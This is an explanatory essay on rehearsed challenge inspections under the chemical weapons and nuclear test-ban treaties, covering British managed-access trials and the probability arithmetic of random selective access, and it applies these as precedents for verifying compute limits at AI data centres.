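# Practice challenge inspections in chemical weapons and test-ban verification as precedents for AI

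## What is a challenge inspection, and why rehearse one?

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit by international inspectors to a site where one member of a treaty suspects another of breaking it. The site can be a chemical plant, an army base or a stretch of desert, and the government that controls it need not have declared it. The chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban treaties of the 1990s both provide for such visits. Governments and treaty organisations have rehearsed them at their own factories and military sites or on open land, often with invented countries and planted evidence. The records of those rehearsals are relevant to how one government could check another's promises about artificial intelligence (AI) when companies train the largest AI systems in guarded buildings that hold commercial and military secrets.

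### Declared sites and suspected ones

Most arms control inspections are routine. A government declares what it has and where, and inspectors check the sites against the declaration. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which bans chemical weapons, each member has 30 days after joining to declare its weapons, their locations and quantities, and any plant that has made them since 1946. It must then open its storage and destruction sites to systematic checks by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

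The weakness of this method is that inspectors visit only the sites a state has declared. Rich Hooper managed a reform of nuclear inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Disarmament Forum* (1999), a journal of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, he compared the agency's routine work to a financial audit. The agency's 2,499 inspections at 670 facilities in 1997 could show that a state's accounts were correct, but not that they were complete. In May 2026, for example, the OPCW reported dozens of chemical munitions that Syria had never declared, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The Syrian authorities supported that search, whereas challenge inspections exist for cases where a government does not want to admit inspectors.

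The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member request an inspection of "any facility or location" under another member's control. Only a state can start the procedure. The OPCW's own staff cannot start an investigation, as its Director-General reminded members in an OPCW (2025) statement. The requesting state sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the Director-General and to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within half a day, three quarters of all its members (31 votes) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision.

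The host is the accused state together with the people who run the site (treaties call it the inspected state party). It has to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, and to give access for that purpose. It may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by negotiating limits on what inspectors see, which is known as managed access. The Director-General chooses the inspectors, who act for the organisation as a whole. The requesting state may send its own representative, the observer, who watches the inspection but is not an inspector. The host can turn the observer away, but the final report then records the refusal.

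That report contains the facts the inspectors found and their assessment of how much access and cooperation the host gave. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. A state that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wrote in the same UNIDIR issue that an inspection can confirm that nothing irregular appears to be going on in one place at one time. Such a finding cannot establish that a whole country is meeting its commitments.

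### The treaties and their status

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans members from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Under the convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. An inspector who finds a tank of such a chemical therefore has to look at order books, plant design and quantities to determine whether it counts as a weapon.

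By August 2002 no member had requested a challenge inspection, according to Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of an expert workshop in Washington. Yet the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States. Tucker lists several things a government considers before requesting an inspection, including the risk of exposing intelligence sources and the prospect of a retaliatory request. Some officials already worried that the procedure would stop deterring violations if nobody used it. Members have nonetheless kept asking the OPCW to be ready to carry out an inspection. An OPCW (2025) note traces these calls for readiness through successive review conferences, including the third, where members asked for a higher standard.

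The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, whether or not they are weapon tests. It opened for signature in 1996 and has 179 parties, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty's preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, but no state can demand an inspection until the treaty enters into force, so every inspection under it so far has been a rehearsal.

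An "on-site inspection" under the test-ban treaty is in substance a challenge inspection, since a member requests it over a suspected explosion. It would need the approval of the CTBTO's Executive Council (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026), whereas a chemical weapons challenge inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Council votes it down. A state with many allies on the council is therefore better protected under the test-ban rule.

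No multilateral inspection regime exists for dismantling nuclear warheads. Governments were still seeking ways to verify disarmament in late November 2026, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has none, nevertheless rehearsed such inspections together. Their exercises belong with the other two sets because they addressed the hardest secrecy problem, which was how inspectors could gain confidence about an object without ever learning its design.

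### Ways to rehearse

The first real challenge inspection would draw intense political attention. Tucker argued that if inspectors handled it badly, they could damage the treaty's credibility. Practice lowers that risk, but different kinds of practice reveal different faults.

The cheapest kind of rehearsal is the tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented case. At Tucker's workshop, for example, 28 experts from eight countries spent three days discussing a suspected weapons plant on a commercial site of about 700 acres in a fictional republic. The scenario called for 30 inspectors, but two airlines flew to the country each day, each with ten free seats per flight, and no charter aircraft was available, so the team could not arrive together. The fictional OPCW was also short of money, which was plausible. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog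 facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the real OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. Tabletop exercises are good at exposing such gaps in transport and funding, and differences in how lawyers read a treaty clause, but they cannot test whether a detector works in the rain or whether a guard will open a door.

A government can hold a trial inspection at one of its own sites, usually with its own nationals playing both inspectors and hosts. The trial is called a national trial inspection if it tests draft treaty procedures, most often those for routine visits to industry, and a practice challenge inspection if the players act out an accusation, often at a sensitive military site. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had all run practice challenge inspections, some with OPCW representatives present.

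These trials mainly test how well the host has prepared. Site managers discover which papers they cannot find and which rooms they never thought about. The trials also reveal behaviour that a discussion would miss. In British trials, inspectors grew suspicious of a host that seemed too helpful, because they felt led. But Tucker points out that the teams had only about ten people, and that a large military or chemical site might need far more. Trials are also limited when everyone involved works for the same government, because a mock inspector who is a colleague with a security clearance poses little threat to the host's secrets.

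A joint exercise between states is somewhat less comfortable. The visitors are foreigners, so the host's secrecy laws really do apply, and each side has to accept the other's instruments and seals before it can trust a result. A joint exercise is therefore a better test of the inspectors' negotiating skill and of whether both sides can trust the equipment. But the states that volunteer tend to be on good terms, so they have little reason to cheat or stall unless the script requires it.

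The largest form is the full field exercise. The CTBTO's version, the integrated field exercise, combines all the phases and techniques of a test-ban inspection. The CTBTO held one in Kazakhstan in 2008 and another in Jordan in 2014. In Jordan, teams used 15 of the 17 detection methods that the treaty allows, according to the Arms Control Association's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14) in Jordan*. A third took place in Namibia, scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua reported about 250 participants and some 150 tonnes of equipment. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reported a search area of about 900 square kilometres and a cost of 150 million Namibian dollars.

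In Namibia, one group played the inspectors, and other participants played the host and the requesting states. The scenario's designers had placed physical evidence in the landscape. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, explained the expense in a Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), by saying that planners cannot foresee everything on paper. Generators, laboratories, translators and tired people have to work at the same time only in an exercise of this scale. Even so, the host had agreed to the visit well in advance, and everyone knew that no one had tested a bomb.

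### What an AI data centre is

An AI data centre is a building or campus that holds large numbers of specialised chips, mounted in racks, with the power, cooling and cabling to run them together. The chips both train AI models and run them. A model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the chips run the model on huge quantities of text or other data, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights to answer requests without changing them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid to train it, so a host would guard them closely.

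The usual measure of a training effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of training

If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and achieve 40 per cent of that for 100 days, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector could count the chips and look up their speed, but could not tell how heavily or how long they had been used just by looking at them.

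That affects what an agreement could ask inspectors to check. One possible limit is a cap on training compute, such as a ban on training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global cap. The data centre in the example would exceed the 10^26 FLOP limit after about 290 days, and it would look the same before and after. Another possible limit is a rule that a named data centre may run existing models but not train new ones. A breach of that rule would depend only on how the chips are used, not on how many there are. Both limits share a difficulty with the chemical weapons ban, because lawful and unlawful work can use the same equipment.

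No treaty yet sets either limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives some reason to think inspectors could check them. Large-scale computing needs a lot of physical infrastructure, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The Board says outsiders could verify, now or soon, the amount of computing and how it is divided between training and running models. It is much less hopeful about examining a model's inner workings. An inspection would therefore deal mainly with chips, power, cables and records, much as a chemical inspection deals with tanks, pipes and order books.

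Inspectors at such a building would first need access to enough racks and logs to determine whether the accusation is true, from a host determined to keep its weights and its customers' data confidential. They would also need to arrive quickly, since an operator might stop a training run, delete records or move the weights elsewhere while they were on their way. A host with something to hide could obstruct the inspection by disputing which buildings the request covers or by repeatedly citing security, and to outsiders this can look very much like legitimate caution.

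## What did governments try out before the chemical weapons ban took effect?

By mid-1991 governments had run more than 40 trial inspections for a proposed chemical weapons treaty. Ross, Sams and Wright (1991), in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, analysed them for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, mainly to estimate how many inspectors the treaty would need and what they would cost. They counted them all as national trial inspections, although some tested routine checks in chemical plants and others were practice challenge inspections, usually at military sites.

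### The call for trials

Negotiators drafted the treaty in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, a body of about 40 states. Their working draft, known as the rolling text, started from a proposal that US Vice President George Bush presented in 1984, and delegates revised the draft at the end of each session. Bush's proposal included challenge inspections, which the British government also argued for in a working paper of February 1984.

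Many governments worried that if any member could send inspectors anywhere, a hostile state could use the treaty to spy on a missile factory or a competitor's laboratory. According to Ross and colleagues, Britain proposed managed access as early as 1986. In the same period, the Soviet Union agreed to declare its stockpiles within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, and attention moved to civilian industry, where inspectors would have to confirm that a plant was not making weapons.

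Governments had little experience with on-site inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was the first disarmament agreement to include them routinely, and American and Soviet teams began inspections under it in mid-1988. That year the conference urged its members to test the draft inspection procedures for chemical weapons at home, and 17 states did so.

### Routine checks in chemical plants

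The draft convention sorted chemicals into lists called schedules. Schedule 1 held those most closely tied to weapons, such as nerve agents, Schedule 2 those with some industrial use, and Schedule 3 those that industry makes in bulk. West Germany held one of the early trial inspections on 9 February 1989, at a multi-purpose plant that made a Schedule 2 substance. Its report, published by the Conference on Disarmament (1989), describes the visit as a check on "non-production". The organisers worked from a common paper on trial inspections that negotiators had issued in September 1988.

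The documents of the Conference on Disarmament (1990) include a model agreement for plants of this kind that shows roughly what a routine check would involve. The host would provide a site plan marking buildings, pipework and sampling points, and describe its production process. Inspectors could then examine the equipment, look for changes since their first visit, take samples, fit seals and instruments, and read the records of what had entered and left the site.

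Some of the difficulty lay in definitions. A plant would have to declare how much of a chemical it could make, and technical experts from several delegations proposed a formula for this:

production capacity (tons per year) = design capacity of one unit × operational hours ÷ planned operating hours × number of units

Suppose a plant has two units, each designed to make 100 tons in 5,000 planned hours a year. If each can run for 6,000 hours, the plant's annual capacity is 240 tons, not the 200 in its design. The experts thought inspectors could settle how many hours the units can run during a first visit. Delegates also discussed whether inspectors should use production log books and how much technical information about the process they would need. A company might regard those details as trade secrets.

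Canada held a trial inspection at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Pointe Claire, Quebec, and reported the results in August 1990. According to a chronology printed with Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990), the trial focused more on how the site consumed a Schedule 2 chemical and mixed it into products than on the chemical's production. It also examined the effect on confidential business information. A drug company is a demanding test because it may lawfully use a listed chemical in a recipe it wants to keep secret. Canada held another trial at the type of small plant where a treaty member may make up to a ton of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for permitted purposes.

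Egypt, France, Yugoslavia, India and Austria all reported trials of routine inspections in 1990, so the practice extended beyond the two Cold War alliances. According to a paper from the Italian institute IAI, written while the treaty was still a draft, the trials prepared states for membership and produced information that could improve the treaty's provisions, including those on confidentiality.

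The trials did not settle how big an inspection should be. Ross and colleagues found that recent cost estimates for the same Schedule 2 plant were based on anything from three inspectors for three days to ten inspectors for five days, or 9 to 50 inspector-days. They attributed the gap to the lack of agreed procedures and equipment. They also thought the trials understated the work involved, because the ones they studied had used only citizens of the host state, whereas an international team would need interpreters and more detailed instructions.

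Estimates of the inspectorate's cost were also uncertain. A Canadian study estimated an average of about $100 million a year for 550 sites. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, estimated about $50 million for 700 sites.

Governments also disagreed about which plants inspectors should visit. Sweden proposed including factories whose equipment could easily make listed chemicals, even if they made none at the time. Some delegations wanted the inspectorate to be able to check other industrial sites on its own initiative, which they called ad hoc verification. Pakistan objected in August 1990 that this would let international officials start "disguised challenge inspections". According to the Conference on Disarmament, Australia reported a trial at a "Schedule 3/other relevant facility" in February 1992. The finished treaty does cover large plants that make certain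 unlisted organic chemicals. The Australian trial may have influenced negotiators, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

### Accusations at military sites

Britain was early to try out challenge inspections. On 15 June 1989, William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, gave the Geneva conference a first paper on British trials at military facilities. He told MPs that Britain was the first country to do such work "as far as we are aware", according to Hansard (1989), the record of the British parliament. In November 1990, a defence minister said without that qualification that Britain was the first (Hansard, 1990).

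By July 1990, Britain's Ministry of Defence and Foreign Office had completed six practice challenge inspections at government-owned sites over two years. They wanted to know whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security interests, particularly at sensitive sites, and to draw lessons for the negotiations. The government submitted its results that month in a 25-page analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

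West Germany followed in August 1989 with a trial at an air force ammunition depot. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) concluded that inspectors could dispel suspicion "with a fairly high degree of certainty" and without learning sensitive information. The inspectors did this by combining random checks with an expert reading of secondary indicators, which are signs that would accompany chemical weapons, such as special protective equipment. The result is encouraging, but the depot had nothing to hide. The organisers also wanted to know whether an inspection could reveal a violation, and this trial could not show how often inspectors would find one.

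France held its first practice challenge inspection on 6 and 7 June 1990, at an army ammunition depot that its own report called "not particularly sensitive". The French concluded that they needed to run more trials, which seems right since they had picked an easy site.

East Germany (the German Democratic Republic) held trial inspections at a chemical plant, described in its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990), and at a military site, described in its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990). It also gave the conference a paper on using trace analysis to exploit "memory effects", the residues that equipment can retain from earlier production. If that works, a host that stops an illegal process before the inspectors arrive may still leave evidence in its pipes. Czechoslovakia also held trials at a chemical plant and a military facility. The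 Czech and Slovak Federal Republic's *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a military facility* (1990) covers the military trial.

In 1990 alone, seven states submitted ten reports on challenge trials, counting the British analysis of six inspections as one. The table lists selected trials of both kinds.

| State | Site | What it rehearsed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Multi-purpose chemical plant | Routine check | 9 February 1989 |
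| West Germany | Air force ammunition depot | Challenge inspection | August 1989 |
| Soviet Union | Military facility | Challenge inspection | Reported early 1990 |
| France | Army ammunition depot | Challenge inspection | 6–7 June 1990 |
| East Germany | Chemical plant | Challenge inspection | Reported June 1990 |
| East Germany | Military site | Challenge inspection | Reported July 1990 |
| United Kingdom | Six government sites | Challenge inspection | Two-year programme, reported July 1990 |
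| Czechoslovakia | One chemical plant, one military facility | Challenge inspection | Reported July 1990 |
| Canada | Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site | Routine check | Reported August 1990 |
| Australia | Schedule 3 or other relevant plant | Routine check | Reported February 1992 |

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed separately in September 1989 to exchange data on their chemical weapons and then to visit each other's sites to check it. They exchanged the data on 29 December and made the visits between June 1990 and February 1991. On three trips, Soviet delegations saw seven American sites, including weapons depots, former weapons plants and two commercial factories, one of them DuPont's Chambers Works in New Jersey. Unlike the national trials, these visits brought in experts from a rival country. But the two governments had agreed on the visits beforehand, and neither was accusing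 the other of anything. They did not reach a preliminary agreement to hold two trial challenge inspections until August 1990.

In February 1991, Britain and Germany reported on two joint practice challenge inspections, according to CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*. In June, Britain reported on practice challenge inspections at civilian chemical plants. So within about three years, Britain had moved from practising at its own government sites to practising with an ally and in private industry.

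### What the British trials taught

Two officials have described what Britain learned. Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, wrote his account in December 1990, just after the programme ended. John Walker presented the lessons at the 2002 workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited. He had joined the Foreign Office's arms control research unit in 1985 and worked on the negotiations until 1992, according to RUSI's *Dr John R. Walker OBE*. Both describe their own government's work, though they are frank about what went badly.

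The early inspections went badly over access. Hosts conceded it "inch by inch", in Cooper's phrase, and inspectors had to argue for each building separately. Sometimes they won the argument and found the building empty. This usually made them more suspicious, and they pressed harder for access everywhere else. The host had wasted the inspectors' time and goodwill protecting nothing, and they could not tell whether the next refusal was equally pointless.

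Cooper's remedy was to do most of the work before any inspector arrived. National officials and local staff should go through the site together and decide what they really have to hide, which might be part of a missile, part of an aircraft or one room. For each sensitive point, they then set the most access they could ever allow, the "bottom line", and work out fall-back positions leading to it. The opening offer can be quite restrictive, and it may be enough. If not, the host relaxes it in stages, going no further than the bottom line.

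An offer of access that improves in stages could easily lead to another dispute over every small concession. The British dealt with this partly by letting inspectors choose which bunkers or zones in a sensitive area to inspect, up to a fixed share, a technique known as random selective access. Preparation also helped, because a host that knows its limits can quickly agree to everything else. Walker even said that no building is so sensitive that the host cannot offer some access to it, provided the host has prepared the site carefully.

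Cooper also thought cooperation was in the host's own interest. The less time inspectors spend on a site, the less they are likely to learn about its secrets, so the host should want to satisfy them quickly. Relations tend to be worst during the reception and first briefing, and improve as the host readily grants reasonable requests. Inspectors who have come to trust the host are more tactful when they reach a sensitive room. But a guilty host has just as much reason to want a short and friendly visit, so inspectors cannot treat good manners as evidence of innocence, and a host should not overdo them.

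Much of Walker's advice to hosts is about how to talk to inspectors. Staff who don't know the answer to a question should say nothing until they have found it, because a wrong or partial answer looks like a lie once the inspectors discover the truth. Hosts should answer fully when nothing secret is involved, so that inspectors have a reason to believe them when they do claim secrecy. Walker also recommends two meetings a day to deal with problems, and suggests using paperwork that domestic law already requires. A safety record kept for years is harder to fake than a document written for the inspectors. Cooper adds that hosts easily forget to control conversation, although an engineer chatting in a corridor can give away as much as unsecured documents.

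A challenge inspection under the treaty lasts at most 84 consecutive hours, including nights, unless the host agrees to more. Walker therefore told inspectors to rank their targets, keep an even pace and visit only the areas relevant to the accusation. They should also check what the host tells them against other evidence, for example by following an audit trail. In a chemical plant, that might mean tracing a delivery from the invoice to the storage tank, through the production log and out again as product or waste. If the quantities do not match, inspectors can ask the host about the discrepancy, but they must allow for innocent explanations such as a spill or a clerical error.

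Walker also warned inspectors not to let the mission revolve around their equipment. Cooper thought that portable devices, which were not available at the time of one British trial, would have made it rather simple to show that certain weapons did not have a chemical filling. But such a device can only settle a narrow question about one object. The team still has to decide which object to test, notice when an explanation does not fit, and negotiate access to the room. Walker observed that tension rises when either side is too pushy or too defensive.

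These are practical lessons from experienced people, not measurements. Six inspections at six different sites, all run by one government, cannot show, for example, that twice-daily meetings make a finding more accurate. The findings about hosts are better supported because the sites held actual military secrets and staff had to decide what to cover up, though nobody's compliance was really in doubt.

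### From "anytime, anywhere" to negotiated access

In 1990 diplomats still described the proposed inspections as "anytime, anywhere", with no right of refusal. Cooper pointed out that a request could therefore name an ammunition depot, a communications centre, a command complex or a nuclear missile assembly plant. It could even name a site whose existence was secret, and the accused government could not plausibly deny that the site was there. The treaty that states agreed two years later kept the inspections' broad reach but allowed managed access.

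Ross and colleagues report that Britain was already proposing managed access in 1986. If so, the basic idea cannot have come from the trial inspections, but the trials did supply a set of working methods. Cooper says the British devised random selective access specifically to avoid the frustration of the early inspections. By 1991 Ross and colleagues could describe a complete British scheme, with routine measures for most sites and exceptional ones for the most sensitive.

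The treaty's wording is the best evidence that the British papers influenced it. Cooper's article of December 1990 lists ways to protect a sensitive site: removing papers from offices, shrouding equipment, logging off computers, turning off devices that display data, and letting inspectors pick a percentage of the places to enter. The treaty's verification annex names all of these as measures a host may take, some in almost the same words. The drafters are unlikely to have arrived at that list without the British papers.

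It is harder to show that the trials persuaded reluctant governments to accept challenge inspections in the first place. On 6 August 1990, less than a month after Britain submitted its analysis, the chairman of the chemical weapons committee, Carl-Magnus Hyltenius of Sweden, reported that consultations were still inconclusive. Delegates had agreed to replace "challenge inspection" with the gentler "inspection on request", but the new term did not last in common use. China was circulating its own position that summer. The United States had suggested that a panel of diplomats from five countries, always including itself and the Soviet Union, screen requests before any inspector set out, but the final treaty has no such panel.

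The end of the Cold War also helped bring about the treaty, according to Walker, who calls the treaty a major accomplishment in a blog post for the British foreign ministry, FCDO (2022). The defence minister who told parliament in 1990 that states had "widely welcomed" the British paper was speaking for the government that wrote it. The official reports may also be tidier than the events. Walker's 2025 history, *Britain and Weapons of Mass Destruction Verification*, includes stories from the exercises that never reached the formal reports, according to its publisher. On the available record, it is reasonable to credit the trials with much of the detail of managed access and with making it easier for military establishments to accept, but there is much less evidence that they broke the political deadlock.

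Negotiators agreed the text in September 1992, and states began signing it in Paris in January 1993. A Preparatory Commission then spent four years finishing technical tasks and building the OPCW. In earlier drafts, delegates had proposed a register of useful material to hand over to the commission, with "experience on trial inspections" as an example of what to include. The commission was also expected to train inspectors for routine and challenge inspections.

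Ross and colleagues had advised that the commission would need a staff of about 50 and should start at least two years before the treaty took effect. They also expected the American government to run mock inspections to train staff at its own facilities. Agencies with no connection to chemical weapons might also have to spend money on preparations, because a challenge request could name one of their buildings.

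## How can a host open a secret building without revealing its secrets?

The chemical weapons treaty lets an accused government take the measures it needs to protect national security, but also requires it to allow "the greatest degree of access" to the places inspectors ask to see. Both rules appear in the treaty's verification annex, in *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. They are hard to reconcile, so under managed access the government and the inspectors negotiate, often room by room, over how to satisfy both.

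### From the first offer to the limit

After the British trials, Cooper recommended that a host decide what it must hide at each sensitive point before the inspectors arrive. Suppose a workshop contains a missile part whose shape is secret. The host might first let the inspectors look from the doorway. If that does not satisfy them, it could cover the part and let one inspector walk in. It could then let that inspector measure the cover. Finally, the host could lift one corner of the cover, but it would stop there to keep the part's shape hidden.

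Inspectors also help protect the host's secrets, because Part X requires them to start with the least intrusive procedure they consider acceptable and go further only if they need to. For example, if they can see from the doorway that a room is too small for the suspected equipment, nobody has to discuss the cover.

East Germany had proposed a more formal version. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes it as a series of increasingly intrusive stages, in which the results of one stage determine whether inspectors go on to the next. The United States used this method in two trials. Fixed stages are more predictable for both sides, but managed access is easier to adapt to an unusual building.

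If a host gives less than full access, Part X requires it to make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern by other means. It must also try to show that anything it has covered or kept closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. In the missile workshop, the host might offer delivery records or a measurement taken through the cover. But "every reasonable effort" is a loose standard, and inspectors who think the host has fallen short can do little except say so in their report.

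### Covers, papers, computers and talk

Shrouding works best when the size of an object is enough to rule out a violation. Greco describes how two earlier treaties used this idea. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the host had to show that a covered object was not a banned missile, for example by partly uncovering, measuring or weighing it. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let a host refuse access to any container that measured less than two metres in at least one dimension. That limit is sensible when inspectors are looking for tanks, but an artillery shell filled with nerve agent is less than a metre long, so chemical inspectors cannot dismiss small covered objects as easily.

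The host may also clear away papers and log off computers, but inspectors need some of those records. Participants in the 2002 workshop that Tucker reported on wanted experts to examine production logs, purchase orders and overtime sheets to check the site's stated purpose and find new leads. The host therefore has to sort its records before the visit. The OPCW did not recruit forensic computing specialists at the time, and a host could limit access to electronic records anyway.

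Some instruments can examine a weapon without opening it. Cooper names X-rays, ultrasound and neutron activation analysis as ways to find out what a munition contains. In neutron activation analysis, the instrument bombards the object with neutrons and detects the radiation that particular elements, such as the phosphorus in nerve agents, give off in response. Inspectors can then check the filling of a shell that the host will not let them dismantle. The measurement may itself reveal secrets, so Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) worked on an information barrier for nuclear warheads. According to the OPCW, the chemical treaty allows a host to restrict the use of certain instruments as long as it still meets its obligation to demonstrate compliance.

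Hosts and inspectors want opposite things from conversation. Tucker's workshop noted that people may say more in an informal setting than in a formal interview, so a host would want to choose and brief the people who talk to the inspectors.

### Two British nuclear sites

The British used most of these measures together at two of their most sensitive sites. The first was a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons in bunkers inside a heavily secured area. The inspectors could see the bunkers from outside, so the host could not deny they existed. It offered to let the inspectors choose 20 per cent of the bunkers to enter, rather than arguing over each one as hosts had done in earlier trials.

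Some of the bunkers the inspectors chose contained nuclear weapons. The host asked the inspectors to wait outside while staff covered the features that would have revealed too much. Meanwhile, the inspectors checked the host's people going in and out to make sure they weren't removing anything. The inspectors then went in without portable instruments, so they had to rely on what they could see.

Cooper lists three benefits of this arrangement. It gave the inspectors the initiative by letting them choose where to go. It kept them from learning how much the whole store held. Cooper says it also showed them that none of the bunkers contained chemical weapons, because the host could not have predicted their choice.

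The second site designed, developed and produced components for nuclear weapons. The host considered one building there especially sensitive and divided it into about forty zones, whose boundaries did not always follow the walls between rooms. When the inspectors asked to go in, the host said the work inside ruled out unrestricted access, but they could enter up to 20 per cent of the zones, or about eight, again of their own choosing.

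Staff covered many objects and areas in the zones with shrouds, keeping each covered object or area small enough that, in their view, it could not hide anything relevant to the treaty. In some very sensitive zones, the host divided the space into sub-zones and offered the inspectors access to a percentage of them. The inspectors included a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper, the team could not work out what the building was for or what kinds and quantities of material it handled.

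Greco reports that the British concluded inspectors can effectively examine even a nuclear weapons store without learning its secrets. Greco counts four trials that used random selective access, which is consistent with Cooper's total of six trials.

The evidence that the method protects secrets is fairly good, since a nuclear scientist had a real chance to learn something and apparently failed. There is much less evidence that it would expose a violation, because the British had hidden no chemical weapons at either site. An inspection that found none would have been correct even if the method could not detect them.

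### What a free choice can show

Cooper's claim about the bunkers is too strong. If the host cannot predict which bunkers the inspectors will choose, it cannot clear out only those, so the ones they enter are a fair sample. But inspectors who enter only 20 per cent of the bunkers can still miss something in the rest.

The chance of finding a violation can be calculated from the number of zones (N), the number that contain a violation (m), and the number that inspectors enter (n). The calculation assumes that inspectors choose zones without any clues, that they always recognise a violation in a zone they enter, and that nothing moves.

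The number of ways to choose n zones out of N is C(N, n). An inspection misses the violation only if all n zones come from the N − m innocent ones, and there are C(N − m, n) ways to choose those. The chance of a miss is the second number divided by the first, so:

chance of finding the violation = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

If only one zone contains a violation, this simplifies to n/N. Inspectors who enter 20 per cent of the zones then have a 20 per cent chance of finding it, whether the site has ten zones or a thousand. If two of forty zones contain violations and inspectors enter eight, the chance of missing both is 32/40 × 31/39, or about 64 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one is about 36 per cent.

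The table gives the results for a building like the British one, and for a more generous host that opens half of it.

| Zones with a violation (of 40) | Chance of finding it with 8 zones entered | Chance of finding it with 20 zones entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 76% |
| 5 | 69% | 98% |
| 12 | 96% | More than 99.9% |

If inspectors enter eight of the 40 zones, their chance of finding a violation exceeds 95 per cent only when at least twelve zones, nearly a third of the building, contain one. If a violation is confined to one zone, they would have to enter 38 zones to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, which would leave the host very little to protect.

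Suppose inspectors arrive thinking there is an even chance that exactly one zone hides a violation. If they enter eight zones and find nothing, their estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent. If they instead suspected a programme spread over twelve zones, the same clean result should lower their estimate from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent.

So the technique is much better suited to some accusations than to others. A government that stored a large stockpile of chemical shells would run a high risk of exposure, because the shells would probably fill several bunkers. A small laboratory would be easier to hide. In Tucker's scenario, one accusation was that the host had failed to declare production of more than 100 grams of the most dangerous chemicals, and a single room could be enough for that.

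Even a 20 per cent risk might deter some governments, because exposure would be very damaging. This is probably the best defence of Cooper's claim, since a guilty host would be gambling if it let inspectors choose freely. But refusing them would also look bad, so a host with one illegal bunker might reasonably decide that a four-in-five chance of a clean report was its best option.

Repeated inspections would help. If inspectors returned to the same site and chose afresh what to inspect each time, the chance of missing a single illegal bunker would be 0.8 after one visit, 0.64 after two and less than 0.05 after fourteen. This could work for routine inspections, but challenge inspections are too rare for it to help much.

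Shrouds and sub-zones can both lower the inspectors' chance of finding a violation. If shrouds mean that inspectors recognise a violation only half the time, their 20 per cent chance falls to 10 per cent. If the host opens a fifth of the zones and then only a fifth of the space within each, the chance of finding something in one sub-zone is 20 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent.

The most important assumption is that the host moves nothing after the inspectors choose which zones to enter. If the host can move illegal items from the chosen zones to the others, the inspectors will find nothing unless they enter every zone or the items leave traces. The inspection of the RAF bunkers was therefore most vulnerable while the inspectors waited outside. Staff had a good reason to go in first, but a guilty host could have given the same reason. The calculation holds only because the inspectors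 checked the people coming out.

This is harder in a building whose zones do not follow its walls, because someone might move an item just by pushing a trolley across a line on the floor. Inspectors would have to watch the boundaries of the chosen zones, or ask everyone to leave the building before they announced their choice. If they could guard all eight zones, they would also do better to announce them all at once, because otherwise the host could move things into a zone they had already checked. The same arithmetic and precautions would apply to a sample of server racks in a data centre.

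### The 2002 workshop's objections

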